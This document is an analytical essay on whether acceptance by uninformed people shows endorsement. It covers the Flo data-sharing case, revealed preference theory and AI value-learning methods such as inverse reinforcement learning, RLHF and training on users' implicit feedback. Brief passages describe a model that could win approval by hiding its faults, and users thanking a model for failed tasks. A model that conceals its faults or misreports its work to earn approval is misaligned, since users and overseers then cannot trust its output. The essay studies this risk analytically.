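# Inferring endorsement from people who do not know what they are tolerating

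## What acceptance shows when people lack the facts

Uninformed acceptance is acceptance of something by a person who lacks, or is wrong about, a fact that might change their attitude to it. Shoppers buy clothes without knowing who sewed them, patients sign forms they have not read, and people use free software without knowing where their data goes. Economists, lawyers and political philosophers disagree about what an observer may conclude from such conduct. The question now also has practical importance for engineers, who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that infer what people value from what they choose, rate and leave alone. Such a system can count a person's silence as approval even when the person does not know the relevant facts.

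Flo, a phone app for tracking periods and pregnancies, is a well-documented case. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged in *In the Matter of Flo Health, Inc* that the company sent health information about millions of users to Facebook from June 2016 until February 2019, and to several other marketing and analytics firms for all or part of that time. Flo's developers gave each action in the app a descriptive title, such as one recording that a user had entered the week of her pregnancy. Facebook's software inside the app collected these titles along with an identifier for the user or her device. In its privacy policies from August 2017, the company told users that it would not share information about their cycles, pregnancies or symptoms.

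More than 100 million people have downloaded Flo since 2016. When the Wall Street Journal reported the data sharing in February 2019, more than 300 users complained to the company, and more than 100 asked it to delete their accounts or data, or said they were leaving. Flo was still the most downloaded health and fitness app in Apple's store that year.

Before the newspaper story, continued use of Flo cannot have shown approval of the data sharing, since a user who checked the privacy policy would have read a denial. Use after the story is harder to interpret, because people had different reasons for not complaining. Some read the story and did not mind, some never saw it, some angrily deleted the app without writing to anyone, and some minded but stayed because the app held years of their records. A company could cite the three hundred complaints against 100 million downloads, or three in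 a million, as proof that hardly anyone minded, but the figure does not distinguish between these groups.

The FTC has since required Flo to get affirmative consent before sharing health data again. On 1 August 2025, a San Francisco jury found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had recorded users' answers without their consent, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta’s Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping* describes. Settlements in the case had reached $59.5 million by June 2026, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a summary by the law firm Labaton. The verdict concerned consent, so it does not show how many users minded.

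### Acceptance, endorsement and the reasons for silence

Acceptance here means not objecting to something, continuing to use it, or rating it well, whatever the reason. Endorsement is a favourable judgement of a thing by someone who knows the facts about it that matter to them. For example, a Flo user can endorse the app without knowing how its servers work, as long as nothing about the servers would change her mind.

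Ignorance is only one reason people may accept a practice without endorsing it. Some people know about the practice and are indifferent to it. Others mind but are resigned because they expect a complaint to change nothing, and after enough years they may stop minding, since people tend to limit their wishes to what seems possible. Others have no better alternative. General Motors (GM), for example, sold data on how its customers drove, but Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026) points out that other manufacturers collect similar data. A driver who objects therefore cannot easily avoid this by switching carmakers.

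Pettit (2018), in *Two Concepts of Free Speech*, argues that silence can carry a message only where law and social norms protect people who speak out. With that protection, others may presume that a person who says nothing is content. Without it, the person might be content or might fear reprisal, and the powerful can interpret the silence however suits them. The Flo case suggests that people must also know about a practice before their silence can carry a message about it. Flo's users risked nothing by complaining, but their silence before February 2019 carried no message about data sharing because they did not know it was happening.

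People can be ignorant of a practice in several ways, and an observer should draw different conclusions from each. A person may not know that the practice exists, like a Flo user who assumed that her entries stayed on her phone. Or she may know of the practice but be wrong about its consequences. A careful reader of Flo's privacy policy would have known that the app contained Facebook's software but wrongly believed that Facebook received little more than device identifiers.

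A person may also choose not to find out. The FTC alleged that GM used a misleading process to enrol drivers in its data-collecting service, but drivers were responsible for some of their own ignorance. Michigan Public reports that a New York Times investigation found that drivers often agree to a carmaker's privacy policy without reading the fine print. Skipping the fine print shows that a driver expected to find nothing bad, or nothing she could change, but it doesn't show how she would feel about what it actually contains. People sometimes even avoid information because they expect to object to it, as a meat-eater who refuses to watch a film about slaughterhouses probably does.

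### How AI systems learn values from behaviour

Value learning means having an AI system work out what people value from evidence such as choices, ratings and statements. According to LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI and rationality, Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that designers give a system a pool of possible utility functions instead of one fixed goal. Each function scores how good outcomes are and has a probability that depends on what the system has observed. Similarly, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that machines start out uncertain about human preferences and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. The idea that behaviour provides information about preferences has a long history in economics, where it is called revealed preference.

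Inverse reinforcement learning is one family of methods for doing this. In ordinary reinforcement learning a designer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the system finds behaviour that earns a high score. The inverse method runs backwards: the system observes behaviour and looks for the reward function that the behaviour would maximise. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes an early definition in which the observed behaviour is "optimal". People are not optimal, so later versions allow for error. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use a standard formula in which the probability that a person picks an option c is proportional to

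exp(β × r(c)),

where r(c) is the reward of the option and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Having seen a choice, the system applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, and shifts its belief towards reward functions that make the choice likely.

Doing nothing counts as a choice under this scheme. If a person could have switched a robot off and did not, the robot infers that she preferred what it was about to do. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, go further and let a robot learn from the state of its surroundings, reasoning that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a carpet that nobody has walked on, although it lies on a route to the goal. The robot infers that people have been avoiding the carpet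 and that it should too.

Such inferences are sensible when people could see what they were leaving alone, but β is the wrong tool when they could not. A low β weakens the evidence from a choice, yet doing nothing still counts in favour of whatever the robot was doing, and the same person's informed choices lose weight along with her uninformed ones. The formula lacks a belief model, an account of what the person thinks is happening when she chooses. Some researchers try to infer beliefs and preferences together. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the general danger that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

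Chatbot developers mostly rely on a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people are predicted to rate highly. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides it into two steps. Developers first collect human judgements, typically by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and fit a reward model that predicts those judgements. They then adjust the chatbot so that it is more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The human judgements are a form of acceptance as defined above, and neither step checks what people knew when they gave them.

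Only 1–3% of users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to a figure cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026). Developers who want to learn from the other users have to decide what a missing rating means.

### Silence as evidence: a worked example

Suppose that half of all people would mind a certain practice if they knew of it. Of those who know and mind, 80% complain, and nobody else does. Let k be the share of people who know. What is the probability that a person who has not complained would mind if they knew?

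A person who would not mind is always silent. A person who would mind is silent unless she both knows and complains, so she is silent with probability 1 − 0.8k. Since the two groups are equally large, Bayes' rule gives

P(would mind, given silence) = (1 − 0.8k) / (2 − 0.8k).

A learner that assumes everyone knows sets k to 1 and gets about 17%, whatever the true value of k.

| Share who know (k) | Probability that a silent person would mind | Error of a learner that assumes everyone knows |
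|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | none |
| 50% | 38% | 21 points too low |
| 10% | 48% | 31 points too low |
| 0% | 50% | 33 points too low |

Silence doesn't change the probability that someone would mind when nobody knows what they are tolerating, and it barely changes it when a tenth of people know. In a population of 1,000 where 500 people would mind and the share who know, k, is 10%, 50 of those 500 know and 40 complain. Of the 960 people who stay silent, 460 would mind, but a learner that assumes everyone knows would estimate 160.

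The example supplies the fact that half of people would mind, which a learner would not be given in real life. A learner that had to estimate this share from the complaints would do much worse. It would assume that the 40 complaints came from 80% of the people who mind, and conclude that 50 people in 1,000 mind, or 5%, when the true figure is 50%. More data would not help, since a population of a million would produce the same 5% estimate with more confidence. The complaint rate is 0.8 times k (the share who know) times the share who would mind, so a learner cannot tell from a low rate alone whether few people mind or few people know. It needs separate information about who knows what.

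The example assumes that people who would mind are no better informed than everyone else. But only their knowledge affects the calculation, because the others stay silent either way. If people who would mind are also more likely to go looking for the facts, silence is better evidence of acceptance than the overall share of informed people would imply. The example is also generous in assuming that 80% of informed people who mind would speak up. If fear or resignation cut that to 20%, a silent person would mind with probability 44% even if everyone were informed, which is the same result the original formula gives when only a quarter of people know. Ignorance and fear can therefore produce the same amount of silence, but disclosure, meaning telling people the fact in question, would remove only the ignorance.

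A similar problem arises in research on chatbots. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study signals such as whether a user copies an answer. They model a copy as the product of two hidden variables, whether the user likes the answer and whether they are disposed to react, so an uncopied answer does not count as a disliked one. The disposition to react varies a good deal. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chatbots in commercial use, mentions that users often skip the thumbs-up when a model asks a clarifying question and save it for the final answer. Wang and colleagues prove that their method recovers true preferences without bias if its estimates of the hidden variables are right.

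A copied answer may show that the user liked it, but a user who does not know that an answer is wrong will copy it happily. Uninformed praise is therefore as much of a problem as uninformed silence. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained a small language model each night on the attempts from that day that had seemed to please users. In one experiment, the users were simulated customers who could see the conversation but not the database in which the model was supposed to carry out their requests. A separate program interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. The percentage may be different for real customers, but the problem does not depend on the customers being simulated because, as Kongsilp puts it, a reaction contains no information that the user did not have.

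### Five answers

So what should an observer, human or machine, conclude from acceptance by people who may lack the facts? There are five main answers.

1. Trust the behaviour. People's choices are the best evidence available, and second-guessing them is worse.
2. Correct the behaviour for mistaken beliefs, by working out what people thought they were choosing.
3. Ask what people would want if they had the relevant facts and reasoned well.
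4. Ask what people would consent to, which is a question about permission and can come apart from what they want. Older arguments from tacit consent, in which silence or conduct stands in for words, belong here too.
5. Tell people, and then ask them.

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much weight a person's actual choice deserves when it is based on a mistake. Gabriel argues that learning from people's existing choices is not enough to make an AI system ethical, because those people could be mistaken. Much of the rest of the disagreement is about three questions of fact.

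If people's attitudes hardly change when they learn what they have been accepting, there is little risk in treating their behaviour as endorsement. But if their attitudes change a lot, and in ways that outsiders fail to predict, estimates of what informed people would want are unreliable and the case for telling people is stronger.

Correcting for mistaken beliefs depends on how much a learner can recover from feedback by people who saw only part of what happened. The complaint example is one reason for doubt, since its data fit more than one combination of knowledge and preference.

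The worked example holds k fixed, but k may change when developers train an AI model on users' approval. A model that gains approval by hiding its faults would lower k as training went on, so a correction that was accurate at the start would be inaccurate by the end.

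## Taking behaviour as evidence of what people want

The case for trusting behaviour comes mostly from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study consumers that did not depend on what went on in their heads. Economists had explained purchases by utility, the satisfaction a person gets from goods, which nobody knew how to measure. Many had officially given the idea up, but Samuelson complained that even the most modern work showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off.

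Some later economists went further and held that a preference is just a pattern in choices, a view known as behaviourism. Samuelson himself was not a behaviourist, as Moscati (2019) argues in *Not a behaviorist*.

### What consistent choices establish

Samuelson's programme rests on a test of consistency. If a shopper can afford either of two baskets and buys the first, she should not buy the second on another day when she could still afford the first. Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves $2 on Monday, and she buys 2 apples and 4 loaves for $10. She could have bought 4 apples and 2 loaves for $8. On Tuesday apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 loaves for $10, although Monday's basket would now cost only $8. No fixed ranking in which more food is better than less can explain both purchases.

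In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat extended the test to any number of purchases. A shopper might buy A when she could have afforded B, B when she could have afforded C, and C when she could have afforded A. Economists call this a revealed preference cycle. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states Afriat's theorem: a set of purchases is consistent with maximising some continuous and increasing utility function if and only if it contains no cycle in which the shopper passed over a cheaper basket at least once.

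So consistent purchases guarantee that at least one utility function fits them. Many others may fit equally well, and the shopper may be badly wrong about what is in the basket. Suppose that she values a shirt at

quality − price − w × p,

where p is the probability, in her opinion, that the shirt comes from a sweatshop, and w is how much that would bother her. If she believes that no shirt in the shop comes from a sweatshop, p is zero for all of them and w drops out of every comparison. Her purchases will pass Afriat's test, and they fit a w of zero as well as a w of 1,000. Watching her buy more shirts at more prices won't help, because p is zero each time.

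Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty. Gabriel notes that any given behaviour is optimal under many different reward functions, and that choosing among them may require controversial assumptions about how rational people are. He adds that people's choices reveal little about situations they rarely meet, such as emergencies.

Defenders reply that the theory does better in practice than these examples suggest. In a lecture for the IFS, a British research institute, the economist Richard Blundell addressed the complaint that revealed preference gives vague predictions when people pass the test and no explanation when they fail. He argued that newer methods can predict within a narrow range how demand will respond to prices, and can also describe how tastes are changing. These are successes, but they concern prices, which shoppers can see.

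### Why trust behaviour anyway

A person who pays $5 for a sandwich shows that she expected it to be worth at least $5 to her, while a person who says in a survey that she would pay $5 loses nothing if she is wrong or is trying to please the interviewer. This is a good reason to prefer purchases to surveys, but a much weaker reason to trust acceptance, because a person gives up as little by keeping quiet as by talking, and almost nothing by staying with a free app.

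People may also have good reasons for not knowing things. Nobody can investigate the origin of every shirt and the terms of every app, so it makes sense to look into a matter only when

probability that the fact would change her choice × gain from changing it > cost of finding out.

Economists call it "rational ignorance" when people choose not to look, and that choice is some evidence of what they want. If reading a privacy policy would take $3 worth of a user's time, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that something in it would make her switch apps, then not reading it shows that she expects switching to be worth less than $30 to her. A defender of revealed preference can fairly say that her ignorance reflects her priorities.

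How much her decision shows depends on the probability, though. If she sees only a 0.1% chance of finding anything, the limit rises to $3,000, and her decision reveals almost nothing about how much she would mind. The probability is her own estimate, and a false assurance such as Flo's can push it close to zero. Her gain from switching is also different from how much she minds. A driver who hates having her data sold has no reason to read the policy if every manufacturer sells it.

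Another argument for relying on behaviour is that the alternatives invite paternalism. An official who thinks people eat badly can always say that they would choose differently if they knew more about nutrition, and nothing they eat could prove him wrong. A company can likewise claim that customers who refuse to share their data would agree if they understood the benefits. Relying on what people actually do limits how far observers can substitute their own tastes. But this is an argument against overriding people's choices, and telling people a fact they didn't know doesn't override their choices. The argument gives no reason to treat a choice made in ignorance of a fact as approval of it.

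Finally, data on behaviour is plentiful. Gabriel rejects revealed preference as a goal for AI, but grants that it uses data a system can easily get, that it would let the system respond in real time, and that economists have studied it thoroughly. Chatbot developers have reason to want such data, because they pay annotators to compare answers, while users chat for free.

### Learning from users' conversations

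*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, describes two ways to train a chatbot on ordinary conversations. The researchers used WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, and had a language model sort the users' messages. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 27% retried the same task with some feedback, such as a complaint that an essay was too short, and just under 5% retried without feedback. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, and the researchers suggest this is because satisfied users often just leave.

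One of the two methods starts from the messages with feedback:

1. A language model summarises the user's past messages into a "persona" of up to five preferences about how the chatbot should respond.
2. When a user tries again with feedback, the chatbot rewrites its earlier answer to take the feedback into account.
3. The rewrite and the original form a pair, with the rewrite marked as better.
4. A separate reward model throws out pairs in which the rewrite scores lower than the original. Further filters remove low-quality pairs.
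5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to produce the better answer and less likely to produce the worse one, given the persona.

The user never sees the rewrite. The method assumes that she would approve of it because it does what she asked.

For the many requests that have no useful follow-up, Jin and colleagues generate 64 possible answers to each. The reward model scores each answer in light of the persona, and training favours the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. For these requests, approval is a prediction from the user's earlier conversations.

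Both methods worked well on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. An AI judge compared its answers with ChatGPT's original ones and estimated which the user would prefer:

| Training | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without seeing the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's feedback | 52.0% |
| Reward model without a persona | 47.9% |
| Reward model with a persona | 51.3% |

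Ten human judges also preferred the two trained models to the untrained one, in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons. But the table suggests most of the improvement did not come from the users. Rewriting without their feedback accounts for 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained, and the reward model without a persona accounts for 15.4 of 18.8. Without the quality filters, training on rewrites raised the score by only 2.5 points, because the raw conversations contained harmful, inconsistent and low-quality messages. The method that performs well therefore uses users' behaviour as evidence only when a reward model's scores support it.

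This approach also depends on users noticing what is wrong. The most common preferences included ones about expertise, length, tone and structure, which a user can judge by reading the answer. In a separate experiment on mathematics, feedback raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. But the users were simulated, and each pointed to the first wrong step in a solution, which human annotators had already found. A real student who asks a chatbot for help with a problem often can't find that step.

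### Learning from the next message

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) does not use a reward model. Its method, self-distillation, trains a model to imitate what it would have done with more information, in this case the user's next message.

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, the model replies with a full sentence, and the user complains that she wanted only yes or no. The researchers show the model the original conversation again, together with the complaint, and measure how likely it now finds each word of its old answer. Each word gets the score

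log P(word, given the conversation and the next message) − log P(word, given the conversation).

If the complaint lowers a word's probability from 40% to 10%, the word's score is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely in future. Words that become more probable get a positive score, and training makes them more likely.

A follow-up therefore counts as approval to the extent that it raises the model's confidence in its answer, as thanks can. When users moved on to something unrelated, scores were mostly close to zero, with some weakly positive. Kleine Buening and colleagues interpret this as the model treating topic shifts as neutral or mildly positive evidence. The method cannot use answers that get no reply, so the researchers left out roughly 6,000 of about 20,000 conversations in a curated part of WildChat.

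Training on the other 14,000 conversations modestly improved the open model Qwen3-8B on a range of tests. Its score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. It also did slightly better at mathematics, coding and creative writing. Training on uncurated conversations produced smaller gains and a small loss on mathematics and coding. Qwen3-8B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, stayed at about 36.5%.

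The method was much better at learning a simulated user's taste. With a user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly answers, a smaller model beat its untrained version more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. The judge was told to consider style and ignore factual correctness, so these figures measure only whether the model learned to write the way the user liked.

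Kleine Buening and colleagues also work out what their method would learn from an idealised user, who tends to choose whichever next message brings her the most reward. If the model updates on that message by Bayes' rule, the average score of an answer y in a conversation x is

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y),

where r is the user's average reward and Z is a normalising term. They interpret this as implicitly maximising the user's hidden reward. But Z depends on the answer too, and it can cancel differences in reward. If two answers would lead the user to type the same things with the same probabilities, they get the same score, however much better one of them is for her. A user who does not notice a false statement will probably type what she would have typed if it were true, and the falsehood then costs the model nothing. The researchers warn that users may also reward misleading answers without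 intending to, a danger that other experiments have measured directly.

### Choice without belief

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began a long series of criticisms of revealed preference with *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). One of his points is that the theory's name implies there is something in a person's mind for behaviour to reveal. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* concludes from this that behaviour may or may not express that inner state, since a person may be acting strategically and may even want to hide her preferences.

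Sen (1993) also argued, in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that in the older theory, economists started from a preference and judged choices by how well they served it. Revealed preference theory, which Sen was criticising, starts from the choices and treats consistency as a property of those choices alone.

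A person's beliefs matter in the same way. Suppose a woman picks a free app over a paid one. The next day the shop adds a third option, the free app without data sharing for $2 a month, and she buys the paid app instead. She learned from the new option that the free app shares data, but judged by her choices alone, she reversed her ranking of the first two apps for no reason. If she had learned nothing, she would have kept choosing the free app and passed the test.

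Other philosophers have argued against the theory mainly by pointing to the role of belief. A man who spoons salt into his coffee from an unlabelled bowl has not shown that he likes salty coffee, and observers know this only because they can guess what he thought was in the bowl. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concluded that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thought its defenders had turned a reasonable wish for testable theories into a mistaken demand that economists never mention mental states.

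Thoma (2020) gives a good answer to this objection in *In defence of revealed preference theory*. Thoma accepts that economists need to know something about beliefs, but only to describe the options a person is choosing between. The man chose coffee with what he took to be sugar, and his preference for that can still be a pattern in his behaviour. Economists can therefore keep the theory if they accept what Thoma calls a limited mentalism.

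But if we accept this defence, we can no longer infer endorsement from uninformed acceptance. A Flo user before February 2019 thought she was choosing an app that kept her entries private, so her choice is evidence only about such an app. An observer applying Thoma's approach must also find out what people believed, which neither of the two training methods above tries to do.

### Gabriel's three problems

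Gabriel's main objections to aligning AI with revealed preferences would apply even if a system could read those preferences perfectly. He points out that people sometimes prefer things that harm them, because they do not know the effects, are addicted, heavily discount the future or want to hurt themselves. A defender can answer that outsiders are bad at telling a mistake from a knowingly accepted risk, such as a mountaineer's. People also learn from harm. Someone who gets food poisoning at a restaurant does not go back, so her later behaviour reflects what she has learned. She can learn this because the harm is quick and its cause is fairly obvious, whereas a woman who sees advertisements for baby clothes has no easy way to connect them to her period tracker.

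He also objects that people have preferences about how others live, and some of these are malicious. A system that counted them automatically could restrict people's freedom because, for instance, their neighbours dislike their sexuality. The usual reply is that a system can learn that a preference exists without acting on it, or can count only people's preferences about their own lives. That seems right, but someone then has to choose a rule for excluding preferences, and that rule cannot be inferred from behaviour.

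The third problem is that people adapt to deprivation. Gabriel cites Sen's observation that someone who has had few opportunities and little hope may accept her situation more easily than someone raised in comfort. She may ask for little because she believes she is entitled to little. Defenders can reply that an adapted preference is still the person's own, and that it is arrogant to tell a contented woman that she does not really want her life. They can also propose offering her more options to see what she does. This is a good test, but a system that only serves the preferences it observes would not need to run it.

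### Evidence and authority

Much of this dispute conflates the claim that behaviour is evidence of what people want with the claim that behaviour settles what should be done. In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen complained that economists give a person a single preference ordering and expect it to describe his choices, reflect his interests, represent his welfare and summarise his idea of what should be done, and he asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?"

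The sacrifices people make when they choose, and the abundance of data on their choices, support only the claim that behaviour is evidence of what people want. Mistaken or incomplete beliefs limit that claim without refuting it, since a choice is still informative about the features the person knew of. Malicious preferences don't weaken the claim, because a neighbour's behaviour may show his hostility clearly, and the only question is whether to act on it. Gabriel sees no obvious reason to give revealed preferences any authority over what AI systems do, and he considers other targets, including informed preferences and people's interests.

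The best reason to give behaviour some authority is to avoid paternalism. A doctor should usually respect a patient's refusal of treatment, even if she suspects that it does not reflect what he most wants, because the decision is his to make. This authority does not depend on choices being good evidence of what people want, but it covers only what they have decided. A Flo user who had never heard that the app sent her data to Facebook had made no decision about that sharing.

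## Inferring beliefs and preferences together

If a choice is evidence only about what a person thought she was choosing, a learner could try to infer her beliefs along with her preferences. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe the can contains it. An observer who knows that he hates anchovies will suspect a mistake.

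Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote an early program that reasons in this way. It describes a person by five things:

- her beliefs, as a probability for each way the world might be
- her utilities, meaning how much she values each outcome
- her discounting type, meaning whether she gives less weight to later rewards and, if so, whether she foresees how this will change her mind
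- her discount rate, k
- her noise level, α, which measures how reliably she picks the option that looks best to her.

The program assumes that she takes an action a with probability proportional to

exp(α × EU(a)),

where EU(a) is the utility she expects from the action, given her own beliefs. This is the formula that Jeon and colleagues use, with α in place of β and expected utility in place of reward. An option can now attract her because she is wrong about it.

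Suppose a person values a reward d steps away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k is 1 and a step is a day, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. Evans and colleagues call her "naive" if she does not foresee this and "sophisticated" if she foresees it and plans around it.

To get from actions back to the person, the program uses Bayes' rule:

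P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ),

where θ stands for all five things at once. It starts by treating every value within set limits as equally likely, then works out how well each combination explains what the person did. The output is a probability for each combination, so the program can report that a person probably likes noodles if she thought the shop was open, without committing itself on either point.

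### The closed noodle shop

Evans and colleagues tested the program on a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. In one example, a person takes the longer of two routes to the cafe. The short route passes a donut store, and the long one passes the noodle shop, which is closed. The person may have been avoiding the donuts or wandering, or may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed.

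A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how the noodle inference works. Leave out the donuts and set α to 1. The walker either prefers noodles, which are then worth 4 more to her than a meal at the cafe, or prefers the cafe. The longer walk costs her 1. If she prefers noodles and thinks the shop is open, she expects to gain 3 by going that way. In every other case she expects to lose 1. The choice formula then gives these probabilities of taking the long route:

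| | Prefers noodles | Prefers the cafe |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the shop is open | 95% | 27% |
| Knows it is closed | 27% | 27% |

Suppose the learner starts by treating all four combinations as equally likely. When it sees her take the long route, the probability that she prefers noodles rises from 50% to 69%. If it also knows that she thought the shop was open, the probability rises to 78%. If it instead knows that she knew the shop was closed, the probability stays at 50%, because her taste in noodles made no difference to her route.

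Flo's users before February 2019 are in a similar position to the walker who knew about the closure. A good belief model would stop a learner from counting their use of the app as approval of data sharing. But their feelings about the sharing didn't affect what they did, so the learner would still have only its initial assumptions about those feelings.

### Comparing the program with people

Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with those of human judges, because the walkers on the map were imaginary and had no true preferences to check against.

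In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew all about the restaurants, and saw two earlier walks that suggested he liked the cafe. They then rated four explanations of a new walk. When the walker headed for the cafe but stopped at a donut store on the way, they gave the highest rating to the explanation that he had given in to temptation. When he took the long way round to the cafe, they favoured the explanation that he was avoiding temptation.

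In the second experiment, Evans and colleagues did not tell participants what the walker knew. They asked 31 people to explain the donut walk in their own words and 40 to explain the long walk past the closed noodle shop. For both walks, the three most common types of explanation were also the three that the program ranked most likely. Mistaken beliefs and simple preferences now came ahead of temptation. People do not seem to assume that others are well informed unless someone tells them so.

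In the third experiment, 50 people saw the walker go to the donut store twice and the cafe once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that he preferred the cafe, because on the day he reached it he had taken a detour that made sense as a way to avoid donuts. A version of the program that did not model temptation inferred that he preferred donuts. Of the human judges, 54% chose the cafe, with a reported margin of error of 7 points, so people may have been evenly split, and the program's 0.59 is not confident either. But both results count against the rule that people value most what they choose most often.

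These experiments show that the program reasons roughly as people do, but people can be wrong about each other. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard of comparison as a priority for later work. Researchers have since extended the approach beyond simple maps. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes systems that use a language model to estimate how likely an action is under each possible set of beliefs and goals.

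### One act, two explanations

The main objection is that behaviour fits too many combinations of belief and preference. Take again the shopper who marks a shirt down by w × p, or how much a sweatshop would bother her times how likely she thinks it is. Suppose she will buy a shirt of doubtful origin only if it costs $5 less than an identical one from a factory she trusts completely. Then w × p is $5, which fits all of these shoppers:

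| Her estimate (p) | How much she would mind (w) | Discount she wants now | Discount she would want if she learned it was a sweatshop shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| 10% | $50 | $5 | $50 |
| 1% | $500 | $5 | $500 |

If she wants no discount, she may know about the sweatshop and not mind, or she may mind a great deal but not suspect it. Her other purchases cannot show which is true, because w and p affect them only through their product. Evans and colleagues' program would return both explanations, with odds that depend on its designers' starting assumptions.

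This problem extends beyond shirts. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of work in economics and machine learning, compares the number of unknowns with the number of facts that behaviour supplies. If a person faces ten situations with two possible actions in each, a complete record of her behaviour supplies ten numbers, which are how often she takes the first action in each situation. By the survey's count, her preferences, her beliefs about what her actions lead to and her patience come to 211 unknowns.

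Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, take the objection further by allowing people to make any kind of mistake. They divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns her wants into behaviour and contains all her false beliefs, biases and lapses. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour in question. More data would not help, since the result holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

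Scientists often face several theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum:

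1. She wants nothing, and follows her behaviour as a fixed rule.
2. She wants only to do whatever she in fact does, and always succeeds.
3. She wants to avoid doing whatever she in fact does, and always fails.

They argue that a sensible explanation is longer because it has to include how strongly each bias affects her. For example, it has to account for why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

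This last step is the weakest. If real beliefs and desires produce the behaviour, a sensible explanation that describes them may be long and still be the shortest available. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the step as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. Their result about opposites is harder to avoid. Given any explanation, they construct another by reversing both the reward function and the planner. If the first explanation describes a person who skilfully pursues something, the second describes a person who hates it and keeps getting it by mistake. Both predict the same behaviour, and the reversal adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

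A few common-sense rules would exclude absurd explanations, such as that people hate everything they do. Ignorance is harder to handle because "knew and did not mind" and "would have minded but did not know" are both ordinary explanations, and neither is obviously simpler.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker in which a single act fits opposite aims. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. She calls his bet, which ends the hand. She may want the money and think that Bob's cards are weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident play that he has the tens. Armstrong and Mindermann note that in practice we could find out which is true by watching how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards. Telling the shopper where the shirt came from would distinguish the rows of the table in the same way.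 Even then, we would be assuming that the shopper believes us and that her reaction expresses what she cares about.

### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour alone. A machine could start with some of these "normative assumptions" and learn the rest.

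Economists usually assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. This makes the mathematics manageable, because they can measure those probabilities and then solve for preferences, but the assumption is false by definition when people accept something without being informed about it. Other economists assume that they know what people want and solve for beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game, a clearer aim than most people have, and inferred from the direction of their serves how likely they thought each serve was to succeed.

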